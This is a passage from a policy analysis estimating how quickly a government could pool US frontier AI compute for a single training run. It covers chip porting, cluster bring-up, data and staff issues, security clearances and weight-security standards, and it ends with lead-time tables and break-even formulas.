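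Porting can also fail. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It trained the model on Nvidia chips instead and used Huawei's to run it. The obstacle can be overcome, since Zhipu, another Chinese lab, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. But the Chinese government would face more porting work if it merged Nvidia and Huawei data centres than the American government would if it used only Nvidia chips.

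### How long bring-up takes

Colossus 1 is the best-documented case of a cluster being brought online quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which draws on satellite images and company statements, dates the start of work on the former Electrolux building to 24 April 2024. The site had about 25,000 H100-equivalents by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, a little over four months after work began. Nvidia said in October 2024 that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

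For a government using an existing campus, the 19 days are the better guide, because xAI spent much of the four months on the building, power and cooling. A government might still need longer than 19 days, because xAI used its own site and only one kind of chip, and it probably started training on only some of its chips.

Later additions went less smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 but only 209,000 from mid-September to early November, when the site was changing its cooling and a third electrical substation was not yet connected. A planner relying on the July figure would have had about a quarter less computing power than expected.

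OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s by December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Those six months include time spent waiting for chips to arrive. CoreWeave's installation time, which excludes that wait, had fallen to weeks by late 2025.

Cloud contracts give an idea of how much testing customers expect. *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes agreements that two smaller cloud companies, IREN and Boost Run, have made public. IREN must run diagnostics, speed tests and network tests before Microsoft gets five days to run its own. If the chips fail, IREN has 15 business days to fix them. Cohere, an AI developer, has seven business days to test each rack it rents from Boost Run. If a rack fails, Boost Run has 20 business days to repair it, Cohere tests it again, and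 Boost Run can have 20 more. A rack that fails twice could therefore take 54 business days, or about 11 weeks.

These tests find broken chips and bad cables. But Cohere runs its tests before installing any of its own software, so they cannot show whether its training program will run well across a whole campus. A government taking over a campus that already trains models could skip much of the hardware testing, but it would still need to test the lab's own program.

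### Anthropic's move into Colossus 1

The closest commercial precedent is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), and expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the agreements only to May, so the exact time from signing to first use is unknown.

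Anthropic probably began using Colossus within days. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, wrote in May that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" (running the finished model to answer users' requests) in the next few days, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic AI’s Thirst for Processing is Consuming Nearly All SpaceX’s GPU Capacity*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the campus by 1 June but has no direct confirmation. Anthropic also planned to add GB200 chips in Colossus 2 throughout June. The agreements cover roughly 325,000 chips across the two sites, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

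The public evidence suggests that the new capacity is for inference rather than training. Anthropic said it would serve paying Claude subscribers and raised their usage limits the same day. Inference also suits a campus with mixed chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that inference does not require the tight synchronization that training does, so a slow chip need not hold up a fast one. Anthropic also had a version of Claude that already ran on Nvidia chips. The deal is therefore good evidence of how fast a lab can move existing software onto a rival's machines, but it does not include the harder step of starting a large pretraining run there.

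SpaceX's other deals started on different schedules. Reflection, a startup that develops openly available models, got immediate access to chips in Colossus 2 in June 2026 and agreed to pay full rent from 1 July, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips, but only from October, according to Digital Citizen's *SpaceX signs massive Google compute deal*. Google's later start may have depended on when SpaceX had chips free rather than on technical work.

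Either party can end Anthropic's agreement with 90 days' notice, and Musk has said that SpaceX might need to take the capacity back if computing became very scarce. Based on Epoch AI's latest estimate of the campus's size, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 105 days. SpaceX could therefore give notice on the first day of such a run and have the campus back before the run finished. A government using a rented campus would want a rated order or a stronger contract before starting.

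### What a mix of chips costs

Tom's Hardware, citing the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, reports that xAI used only 11% of Colossus 1's theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. It attributes the gap mainly to Colossus 1's mix of chips.

The mix of chips alone cannot explain such a large gap. Epoch AI counts about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s, and 30,000 B200s. H200s do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, and B200s are about two and a half times as fast. If every chip received the same amount of work, the B200s would run only as fast as H100s, and the campus would deliver 230,000 H100-equivalents instead of 276,000, a loss of 17%. Engineers could recover some of that by giving the B200s more work.

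The rest of the gap must have other causes, perhaps the network, the software or idle chips. The 105-day estimate for a run of 10^27 operations assumes that the chips reach about 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. If a new lab also reached only 11%, the same run would take a little over a year. The lab could also avoid the mixture by pretraining on the 200,000 H100s and H200s and using the B200s for reinforcement learning.

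### New faults at a new scale

A program that works on 10,000 chips can fail on 100,000, because rare faults become frequent. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a run on the 230,000 chips in Colossus 1 would be interrupted about every 13 minutes. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google described hardware failures interrupting the run several times an hour.

The effect of these interruptions depends on how quickly the run recovers. If the run lost ten minutes to each interruption, the chips in Colossus 1 would do useful work only 57% of the time. Google's software lets the healthy chips continue while engineers repair the faulty group, which reduces the loss to tens of seconds. At 30 seconds per interruption, the Colossus 1 chips would do useful work 96% of the time. A lab moving to another owner's campus would have to make its own recovery software work with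 unfamiliar machines.

Other faults slow the run or introduce errors without stopping it. A straggler is a machine that runs slowly, for instance because it is overheating, and delays the rest. A chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google reruns suspicious calculations to find these chips.

OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 shows how much work a large jump in scale can take. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the team said they had begun preparing about two years before the model's release and had carried out large trial runs. They still started the main run with known problems unsolved. Machines failed much more often early in the run than later, once engineers understood the new hardware. Several crashes that seemed unrelated were caused by a single rare bug in PyTorch's summation function.

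The same team estimated that by then five to ten people could retrain a model like GPT-4, which had originally taken most of the company's effort. Much of the difficulty comes from doing something for the first time. Leading labs have already done many 10^26 runs, so the two years of preparation for GPT-4.5 are a poor guide to how long it would take to prepare one in 2026.

A careful team on a new campus would test in stages, perhaps on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 chips and then on all of them. If each stage took between two days and a week, including repairs, testing would take one to four weeks. A run of 10^28 operations would need longer testing because the team would also have to try a larger model and different training settings.

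### How much AI agents shorten the work

AI coding agents help most with kernels. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster. The company said such tuning now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Meta later reported that its KernelEvolve system had cut the time needed to write kernels from weeks to hours, for chips including Nvidia's and Meta's own.

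In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a test kernel up to 427 times faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold gain on that test as equal to about 40 hours of an expert's work. Labs have released much stronger models since, so agents in December 2026 can probably do better than these results. All three companies were describing their own systems, but kernel results are easy to check, since an agent can compare a new kernel's output with the old one's and time both.

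A complete port is harder to automate because some errors appear only after thousands of steps or on tens of thousands of chips, and every large test occupies expensive machines. Fixes for rare faults also take a long time to confirm, however quickly an agent writes them. If a bug causes a crash once every three days on average, engineers need about nine days without a crash to be 95% sure that a fix has worked.

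If a six-month port took three months of writing and tuning code and three months of testing, and agents cut the coding to two weeks, the port would still take three and a half months. Agents could also shorten the testing by reading logs and finding the causes of failures faster, but there is little public evidence of how much time this saves on a frontier run.

### Time ranges

Labs publish little about how long their ports took, so the ranges below are judgements. They assume the campus is already running and the lab has access to it.

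| Situation | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| The lab's own campus, for a run of a size it has done before | Under 1 week |
| Another owner's campus, with a chip family the lab already uses | 2–6 weeks |
| Several sites with different families, all familiar to the lab, doing separate jobs in a divided run | 2–6 weeks |
| One pretraining run across two families that the lab already uses | 2–5 months |
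| Pretraining on a family that is new to the lab | 3–9 months |

With a single familiar chip family, it should take about a week to install software and check machines, one to four weeks to run staged trials, and up to a week to make repairs. Preparing for a run much larger than any the lab has done could take up to three months. If the run is divided among sites, they can prepare at the same time.

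Pretraining one model on two chip families takes longer because the lab must show that the small numerical differences between them do not harm the model. In the nearest public example, Google trained one model on two generations of TPU, which are much more alike than a TPU and an Nvidia chip. For a family that is new to the lab, the range includes two to six months for porting the code and one to three months for trials. Linking eight campuses for a run of 10^28 operations would save at most about 99 days, so even a three-month port would cancel nearly all of that saving.

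## Data, model weights and staff

Once a lab's program runs well on a campus, the run still needs training text, a recipe (the model's design and training settings) and people who can follow it. A leading lab already has all three. A merged project might also want other labs' data, methods and researchers, along with government records, and officials might refuse to start until everyone has a security clearance. Each of these delays the run only if training cannot start without it.

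### Pooling data

Frontier labs train on web pages, books, code, licensed archives, synthetic data and records of how people use their products. The research organization RAND noted in a 2024 study of model security that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Rival labs therefore hold much of the same text, and the data that one lab has and another lacks tends to carry the most legal restrictions.

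Publishers that license their archives to one lab do not usually let it share copies with others. Labs also promise not to train on business customers' data without permission. In a 2025 court settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books it had downloaded, so it could not lawfully contribute those files to a shared pool. The Defense Production Act protects companies that break contracts to comply with it, but it may not protect them if they violate a court order or a privacy law. Lawyers would have to review each data source.

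The technical work is faster. Each lab has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The same number stands for different text at different labs, so engineers have to tokenize the original text again. A collection of 100 trillion tokens takes up about 400 terabytes. Processing it on 10,000 cores, each handling 5 megabytes a second, would take a little over two hours. Copying it between sites over a 100-gigabit link would take about nine hours.

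Engineers would also have to remove duplicates, because a model that sees the same page many times wastes computing and tends to memorize it. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long. Instead, engineers break each document into short phrases and calculate a signature, a list of numbers built so that two documents match at any position with a probability equal to the share of phrases they have in common. They cut the signatures into bands and compare only documents that match on a whole band. If the share in common is s and there are b bands of r numbers:

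chance of comparing two documents = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five numbers, the method catches 99.96% of pairs that share 80% of their phrases and unnecessarily checks about 5% of pairs that share 30%. The work is easy to split across ordinary processors.

Deciding how much of each source to use takes longer, because labs test mixtures by training small models on them. But the run can start on the leading lab's own mixture, and engineers can add new sources later, as lawyers and testers approve them. The lab has already trained frontier models on its own data, so pooling data does not add to the shortest possible lead time for runs of 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

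A run of 10^28 operations might use up all of one lab's text. At six operations per weight per token, a model with two trillion weights would need about 830 trillion tokens, or more if only some of the weights process each token. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. Other labs' collections would not close that gap, since they draw on the same public text, but synthetic data could. If 100,000 chips each generated 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce the missing 530 trillion tokens in about two months, and could do so during the run. It is uncertain whether that text would teach the model as much as human writing.

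### What the state could add

Governments hold scientific measurements, satellite images, health and tax records, and classified reports. Little of this is ready for training. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission gave the Department of Energy 120 days just to identify an initial set of data and models and to plan how to add more. Privacy laws also limit the use of tax and census records, even those that are ready for training.

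Classified text would cause a larger problem, because models can reproduce passages from their training data. Officials would probably have to treat the weights as classified, clear every engineer who handled them and secure every machine that held them. The government could avoid this by training the main model on unclassified text, without waiting for the state's data, and later training a copy on classified material inside a secure facility.

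### Starting from one lab's recipe

The training recipe matters more than extra data because it determines how many operations the run needs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, a run that would take 96 days on 300,000 chips with the newest methods would take about 190 days with methods eight months old and about 270 days with methods a year old.

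Some of this knowledge is easy to pass on. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Fitting the idea into an existing program takes longer because improvements often depend on other choices in the model's design. Combining the best parts of three labs' recipes would therefore mean repeating small-scale tests that each lab has already done. A government in a hurry would use one lab's entire code and recipe and save the other labs' ideas for the next model.

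Nor could it combine the labs' finished models by averaging their weights. The models usually have different numbers of layers, different layer sizes and different tokenizers, so their weights do not correspond. Even two models of identical design would not match if each lab had trained its own from scratch. In its simplest form, a layer computes W₂·f(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f acts on each of the layer's units separately. If P is any reordering of the units, then

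W₂Pᵀ · f(PW₁x) = W₂ · f(W₁x)

Reordering the units in a network's layer moves its weights but leaves its answers exactly the same. Suppose one model's first unit responds to dates and its second to names, while another model has them the other way round. Averaging the two models' weights would produce two units that each respond weakly to both. The number of possible orderings of a 1,000-unit layer has more than 2,500 digits. Low-communication training avoids this problem because all its copies of the model start from the same weights.

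A rival's model can still generate synthetic data or score the new model's attempts. The rival can run it on its own machines, so the weights don't have to move.

### Whether the staff would stay

A written recipe may not be enough, because the government could seize files and machines but not tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit. Labs make critical decisions under time pressure, often by judgement, and a handful of specialists in areas such as optimization or numerical stability can determine whether a lab is at the frontier.

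The staff who have the necessary expertise can also leave. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many core researchers are rich enough to care more about a lab's mission than about another million dollars. In the essay's hypothetical scenario, the government forces a lab to retrain its model. Nobody resigns at first, but people stop working late and write more documents to protect themselves, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four key people leave within a month, and their managers have to reorganize whole teams.

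The government could keep paying researchers through their existing employers, so they would not have to accept civil-service salaries. In a war, many would probably want to help, as scientists did on the Manhattan Project. After a merger, they would also have fewer rival labs to move to. jhallard's scenario unfolds over many months, but a run of 10^26 operations on a large campus could finish in about ten days.

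Past protests at AI companies are mixed evidence on whether staff would resist a government order. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within three days to follow him to Microsoft. The board gave way, and Altman returned within a week. Staff who saw a government order as an attack on their company could make the same kind of threat before a run began. But Microsoft had offered all the OpenAI employees jobs, and signing a letter is a much smaller step than leaving. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and only about a dozen reportedly resigned. The signatories still got much of what they wanted, since Google did not renew the contract.

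Departures have hurt the labs people left less than the essay might suggest. A group of senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model at about the same time, though it also had to raise money and build everything from nothing. xAI moved faster, launching in July 2023 with a dozen founders, mostly from other leading labs, and releasing a model that November that beat GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Experienced people can therefore build a working training program in months, but not necessarily one at the frontier.

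Meta's experience suggests that money alone cannot speed this up much. It hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Meta had plenty of chips, so hardware was probably not the main obstacle.

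The closest example of merging two strong teams is Google's combination of its Brain and DeepMind labs, announced on 20 April 2023. By 10 May Google was training their joint model, Gemini, and it released the first version in December. The two labs had the same owner and had reportedly begun working together before the announcement. Rival companies would have neither advantage, so three weeks from announcement to training is close to the best a government could hope for.

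All of this favours leaving the chosen lab's team in place and adding a few outside specialists. If the staff were willing, this would add nothing to the lead time. If they cooperated grudgingly and worked at half speed, as in jhallard's scenario, moving to a familiar kind of chip on another owner's campus might take 4 to 12 weeks instead of 2 to 6. If most of the team left, the delay would be closer to xAI's or Meta's.

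The risk may be shrinking because AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code, and jhallard concedes that automation could reduce the number of people a lab cannot replace. A government could more easily manage a lab that depended on 15 executives and their automated systems than one that depended on 200 researchers. Nobody knows how soon labs will become that automated, and the judgement needed in a very large run may be among the last things they automate.

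### Clearances and foreign staff

Officials might want everyone who works on the model to hold a security clearance. For employees of US contractors, a first Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. Opening the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. A government official presented these figures at an advisory committee meeting, which ExecutiveGov dates to 2 September 2026. A researcher who applied on 5 December and waited the average time would get a Top Secret clearance in early August 2027, long after most of the runs considered here could have finished on one large campus.

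The figures may overstate how much the process has slowed. Earlier in the year, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for a Top Secret clearance, but that figure covered only the fastest 90% of cases, while the new figure covers all cases.

A government could cut the wait by vetting AI staff first. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports more than 152,000 pending investigations in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), so a thousand lab employees would add less than 1%. The council also estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, based on completed forms, fingerprints and quick record checks. That figure includes many low-risk jobs, and only about half of agencies had supplied data a quarter earlier. Still, the council's target for most high-risk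 cases is 45 days, so one to two months is a reasonable estimate for a small, urgent group. Staff who already hold a clearance can start much sooner, since the Pentagon accepts transferred clearances in about two days.

Citizenship is harder to get around. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, and nobody has published a count of foreign nationals at the leading labs. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier labs were born abroad. That is one person's estimate, and some of those researchers have since become citizens. If half of a 400-person team was born abroad and half of those had become citizens, a citizens-only rule would exclude 100 people.

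Many Chinese researchers have built their careers in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed a group of Chinese AI researchers and found 87 still at US institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies. Excluding such people could push them towards Chinese labs, which now offer work close to the frontier. Suspicion alone may make some leave. According to The Lowdown Blog (2025), Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

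The government can admit some of them through a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a foreign national see certain classified material, normally up to Secret. Harris and Harris want to expand its use. They also propose a faster vetting process that draws on commercial and online data, and the president could approve that process by executive order. The government could also leave the training run unclassified and require clearances only for the few people who handle the finished weights or the state's secrets.

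### Secure sites

The strictest published standard for protecting a model is Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in a 2024 RAND study. It is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. According to the study, no organization could yet meet it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the study's lead author, Nevo, says that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it at that level.

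In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft of detailed rules, after working with security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The draft requires the weights to be kept in windowless, radio-shielded rooms with no connection to outside networks, where two fully vetted people must be present at all times. The AI chips need security features that designers have to include before manufacturing begins, and the best current chips lack some of them. Thiergart and colleagues write that organizations cannot add these protections at short notice, and aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. A government that decided on a training run today and insisted on SL5 would therefore wait two to three years.

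Their rules would also probably prevent a linked run, because each secure area for weights must sit inside a single facility and large transfers out of it must travel on encrypted disks. A divided run would be possible only if each site that attempted reinforcement-learning tasks had its own secure area, because the machines there need the weights. A two-trillion-parameter model would fit on one disk, and a courier could bring a new copy every day. But if the main campus updated the model every five minutes, those sites would fall up to 288 versions behind, instead of the usual two to five.

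Bring-up would also take longer. Engineers could not edit code inside the secure area, and each change would need testing and a digital signature before use. If a team needed 20 fixes during its trials and each one waited a day, the rule would add almost three weeks.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in conversations and memories as well as files. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would work only at approved sites, might live there, and could not move between the most sensitive projects. That last rule conflicts with a merger's purpose of combining what the labs know. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought strong physical protection was essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted it.

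The table shows how long each level of secrecy would delay the run if officials insisted on having it in place first. The ranges are judgements based on the figures above.

| Requirement | Delay if it must come first | Overlap with training |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's existing security, with shorter access lists | 0–2 weeks | Yes |
| Urgent vetting of a core team | 1–2 months | Yes, with provisional access |
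| Top Secret clearance for all staff | About 8 months, less with priority | Partly, and many foreign staff could never qualify |
| Security Level 5, with site and chips ready in advance | 3–6 months | Only if training happens elsewhere |
| Security Level 5 from scratch | 2–3 years | Only if training happens elsewhere |

The range of three to six months for a prepared site comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the draft. The group wants labs to be able to switch to the highest security level within that time once they choose to. No lab has tried this yet.

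Much of the security work can overlap with training if the government accepts more risk at the start. The lab could train on its existing campus while engineers prepared a secure site for running the finished model, then move the weights there when the run ended. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that proven technology is enough to build such a site today.

Locking up the weights afterwards would protect the finished model but not the methods behind it, which a spy could learn during the run and pass on in a short conversation. A government that fears theft of the model can therefore start in weeks and add protection as it goes, but one that fears theft of the methods must either delay for a long time or start with people it has not fully vetted.

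## Adding the steps into a time estimate

Vetting and some of the other preparation can happen while a model trains, so adding up every step would overstate the lead time. The lead time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it.

The order or contract comes first, because an owner that has not agreed to anything has no reason to move its customers. After that, two kinds of work can go on side by side. Owners clear current users off the machines, and the lab then installs its software and tests each site. Meanwhile, network engineers set up the links between sites. A linked run also needs joint trials, in which the campuses practise training together, and these can't begin until both the sites and the links are ready:

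lead time = order + the longer of (clearing + site tests) and (links) + joint trials

Vetting is missing from the formula because officials can let the lab's engineers work on provisional access while the checks continue.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The figures below are this report's own estimates, combining the ranges given earlier for law, links, software and staff. Each cell gives low, middle and high estimates in weeks. The linked run uses about 10^28 operations, since smaller runs would rarely justify the effort.

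| Step | Priority run | Divided run | Linked run | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order or contract binds the owners | 1 / 3 / 8 | 2 / 4 / 10 | 2 / 4 / 10 | Deadlines for rated orders, the Pentagon's 2026 terms, the steel case |
| Clearing current users | 0 / 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 | Judgement, helped by Anthropic's move into Colossus 1 |
| Installing software and testing each site | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 22 | Start-up of Colossus 1, cloud acceptance tests |
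| Links between sites | none | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 9 / 39 | Microsoft's fibre network |
| Joint trials | none | none | 4 / 8 / 13 | OpenAI's preparation for GPT-4.5 |
| Vetting a core team, alongside the rest | 4 / 6 / 9 | 4 / 6 / 9 | 4 / 6 / 9 | Federal vetting targets |
| Sum of all steps | 6 / 11 / 22 | 10 / 18 / 32 | 14 / 33 / 97 | |
| **Lead time** | **2 / 5 / 13** | **5 / 10 / 20** | **9 / 21 / 62** | |

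In the middle case, a priority run starts after about five weeks, a divided run after ten weeks and a linked run after nearly five months. The order takes up more than half of the priority run's lead time but only a fifth of the linked run's. Faster legal work would therefore cut a much larger share of the lead time for a priority run than for a linked one, which depends on optical equipment and testing.

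The estimate for clearing users has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic seems to have started using Colossus 1 within days of renting it, but the owner had already moved its own training elsewhere. The low figure of zero assumes the lab gives up its own research machines, so no customer has to move. The high figure of four weeks allows for moving a large public service to other data centres.

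A priority run could start fastest if a lab already had a run waiting. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov writes that Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run to January 2027. A lab in that position would have its recipe, data and chips ready, so the government would mostly have to negotiate.

The middle figure for a linked run is probably too optimistic, because the run has to wait for the slowest campus. Suppose each of eight campuses has an even chance of being ready by a certain date and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all eight are ready by then is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. For an even chance that all eight are ready, each would need a 92% chance of being ready. Real delays are often related, since a shortage of optical parts would hit several sites at once, and this makes it more likely that all eight are ready than the calculation suggests.

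### Resistance, war and preparation

The next table changes one condition at a time and leaves the other steps at their middle values. All figures are in weeks.

| Condition | Priority run | Divided run | Linked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| An owner of the chips resists | 9 | 16 | 27 |
| The lab refuses to train the model | 32 or more | 36 or more | 47 or more |
| War or attack, with emergency deadlines | 2–3 | 6–7 | 17–18 |
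| Contracts, links and rehearsals in advance | 1–2 | 3 | 5 |
| Top Secret clearances for all staff first | 37 | 41 | 52 |

An owner that resists delays the project by only weeks, because it has few grounds to refuse a rated order. A lab that refuses could hold up the project for as long as the Anthropic litigation lasted, and might win. The government would then do better to ask another lab. If the next-best lab agreed at once, the lead time would be about five weeks again, though the model might be weaker.

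In a war, emergency deadlines would cut the legal step to days, but they would not make amplifiers available sooner or shorten a trial. If the war stopped chip deliveries from Taiwan, existing chips would become more valuable, so their owners might bargain harder even as courts became more willing to back the government.

Preparation helps the linked run most, cutting its lead time by about three-quarters. The figures assume that the government has signed contracts like those of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, that the owners have already lit the fibre, and that the lab has practised training across the same campuses. A government would also need to know what each machine is doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log every job by user, chip type and chip-hours, and that an independent auditor check the totals. They want to slow AI development,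 but officials could use the same records to see which chips they could clear first.

Clearances affect the start date more than any other condition a government controls. If nobody could touch the machines until the urgent vetting was finished, a priority run would start after eight weeks instead of five. If everyone needed a Top Secret clearance, it would start after about eight and a half months.

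### When pooling pays

Suppose that a run takes W days on one campus, and that a pool with N times the computing power would finish it in W/N days. Pooling then saves W − W/N days of training, so it pays only if

extra set-up time < W(1 − 1/N)

A pool of equal campuses finishes before a single campus only if its extra set-up time, meaning how much longer it takes to start, is less than the training time it saves. With five campuses, that limit is 240 days for a run that would take 300 days on one campus, and 8 days for a run that would take 10. Two campuses save half of the single-campus training time, five save 80% and ten save 90%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few partners, while each further campus adds another chance of delay.

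In the middle estimates, a linked run takes 16 weeks, or 112 days, longer to start than a priority run. The table compares this delay with the limit for several runs, assuming five equal campuses that lose nothing when they work together.

| Run | Size of each campus (H100-equivalents) | W | Limit on extra set-up | Does a 112-day delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 300,000 | 10 days | 8 days | No |
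| 10^27 operations | 300,000 | 96 days | 77 days | No |
| 10^27 operations | 1.4 million | 21 days | 17 days | No |
| 10^28 operations | 1.4 million | 207 days | 166 days | Yes |
| 10^27 operations | 98,000 | 295 days | 236 days | Yes |

Many recent runs are smaller than any of these. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that some of the company's 2026 models took well under 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that since June Anthropic has advised regulators to set their threshold for large developers' models at 10^25. A campus of 300,000 H100-equivalents would finish a 10^25-operation run in about a day, so a merger would save less than a day.

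The last row is closer to China's position. If Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% as much computing power as the 1.4 million H100-equivalents planned for Colossus 2, it has about 98,000 H100-equivalents. With campuses of that size, China could spend almost eight months linking five of them and still finish a 10^27 run sooner than on one. Porting software between chips might take up much of that time, since Chinese data centres mix Nvidia and Huawei chips.

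For the United States, linking campuses might not finish even a run of 10^28 operations sooner than a single campus would under less generous assumptions. A pool of 4 million chips has about 2.9 times the computing power of a 1.4-million-chip campus and would save 135 days of training. Set-up would take an extra 112 days, leaving a gain of 23 days. If drift wasted a third of the pool's computing power, the linked run would finish about two weeks later than the single campus. With the low set-up estimates, the linked run would finish 50 to 86 days sooner, and with the high ones, seven or eight months later.

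Under the rule, the first campus waits until the others are ready, but it could start training at once and the others could join after S days. The run would then take S + (W − S)/N days, which is less than W whenever S is less than W. For the same 10^28 run, with S at 112 days and nothing lost to drift, training would take 145 days, compared with 184 if the first campus waited for the others and 207 if it trained alone.

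This plan is attractive, but engineers would have to test the links without the main campus, which would be busy. The lab would also have to choose the model's size before knowing how much computing power it would eventually have.

A divided run can grow in the same way with less risk, because the main campus can pretrain alone for weeks before the run needs much reinforcement learning. The run's lead time includes the wait for the other owners' machines, but training could begin about as soon as in a priority run.

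### Merging or waiting

A government could also leave the companies alone and let the leading lab grow. Berg and Ho expected a merger to bring a four- to fivefold gain, which equals 12 to 14 months of that growth. The linked run's lead time is two months in the low case, but in the high case it is more than 14 months, which would cancel the whole advantage.

Waiting can even be the fastest way to finish a very long run, because a lab that starts later has more chips. Suppose that a lab's computing power grows fourfold a year and that a run would take W years on the machines it has now. If the lab waits t years and then trains on whatever it has, it finishes after

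t + W/4^t years

Waiting shortens this total only if W is greater than 1/ln 4 years, which is 0.72 years or about 263 days. A run of 10^28 operations on 1.4 million chips would take 207 days, so the lab would finish soonest by starting immediately. The same run on 300,000 chips would take 965 days. In that case, the lab would finish soonest by waiting 342 days and then training for 263 days, for a total of 605 days.

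Linking five campuses of 300,000 chips each would be much faster than waiting. With the middle lead time of 147 days and 193 days of training, the run would finish in 340 days. But a priority run on one campus of 1.4 million chips would be faster than either, taking 242 days, with 35 for preparation and 207 for training. A government with access to one very large campus therefore gains less from combining campuses than the increase in total computing power suggests.

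A pool that takes in no new chips also loses share as the world's AI computing capacity grows. That capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Over the 62 weeks of the linked run's high estimate, it would grow about fourfold, and a pool that began with a quarter of it would end up with 6%. Growth may be slower now, since that average includes a surge in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

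### What displaced users would lose

Clearing machines for a training run takes them away from customers, other researchers and recommendation systems. How much is lost depends on how scarce computing is, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In June, Bogaart and colleagues summarized a model by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of how many tokens the world's chips could serve. Supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. They warned that direct comparisons were difficult. But if the gap were growing that fast, users who lost access to their chips would find little spare capacity elsewhere.

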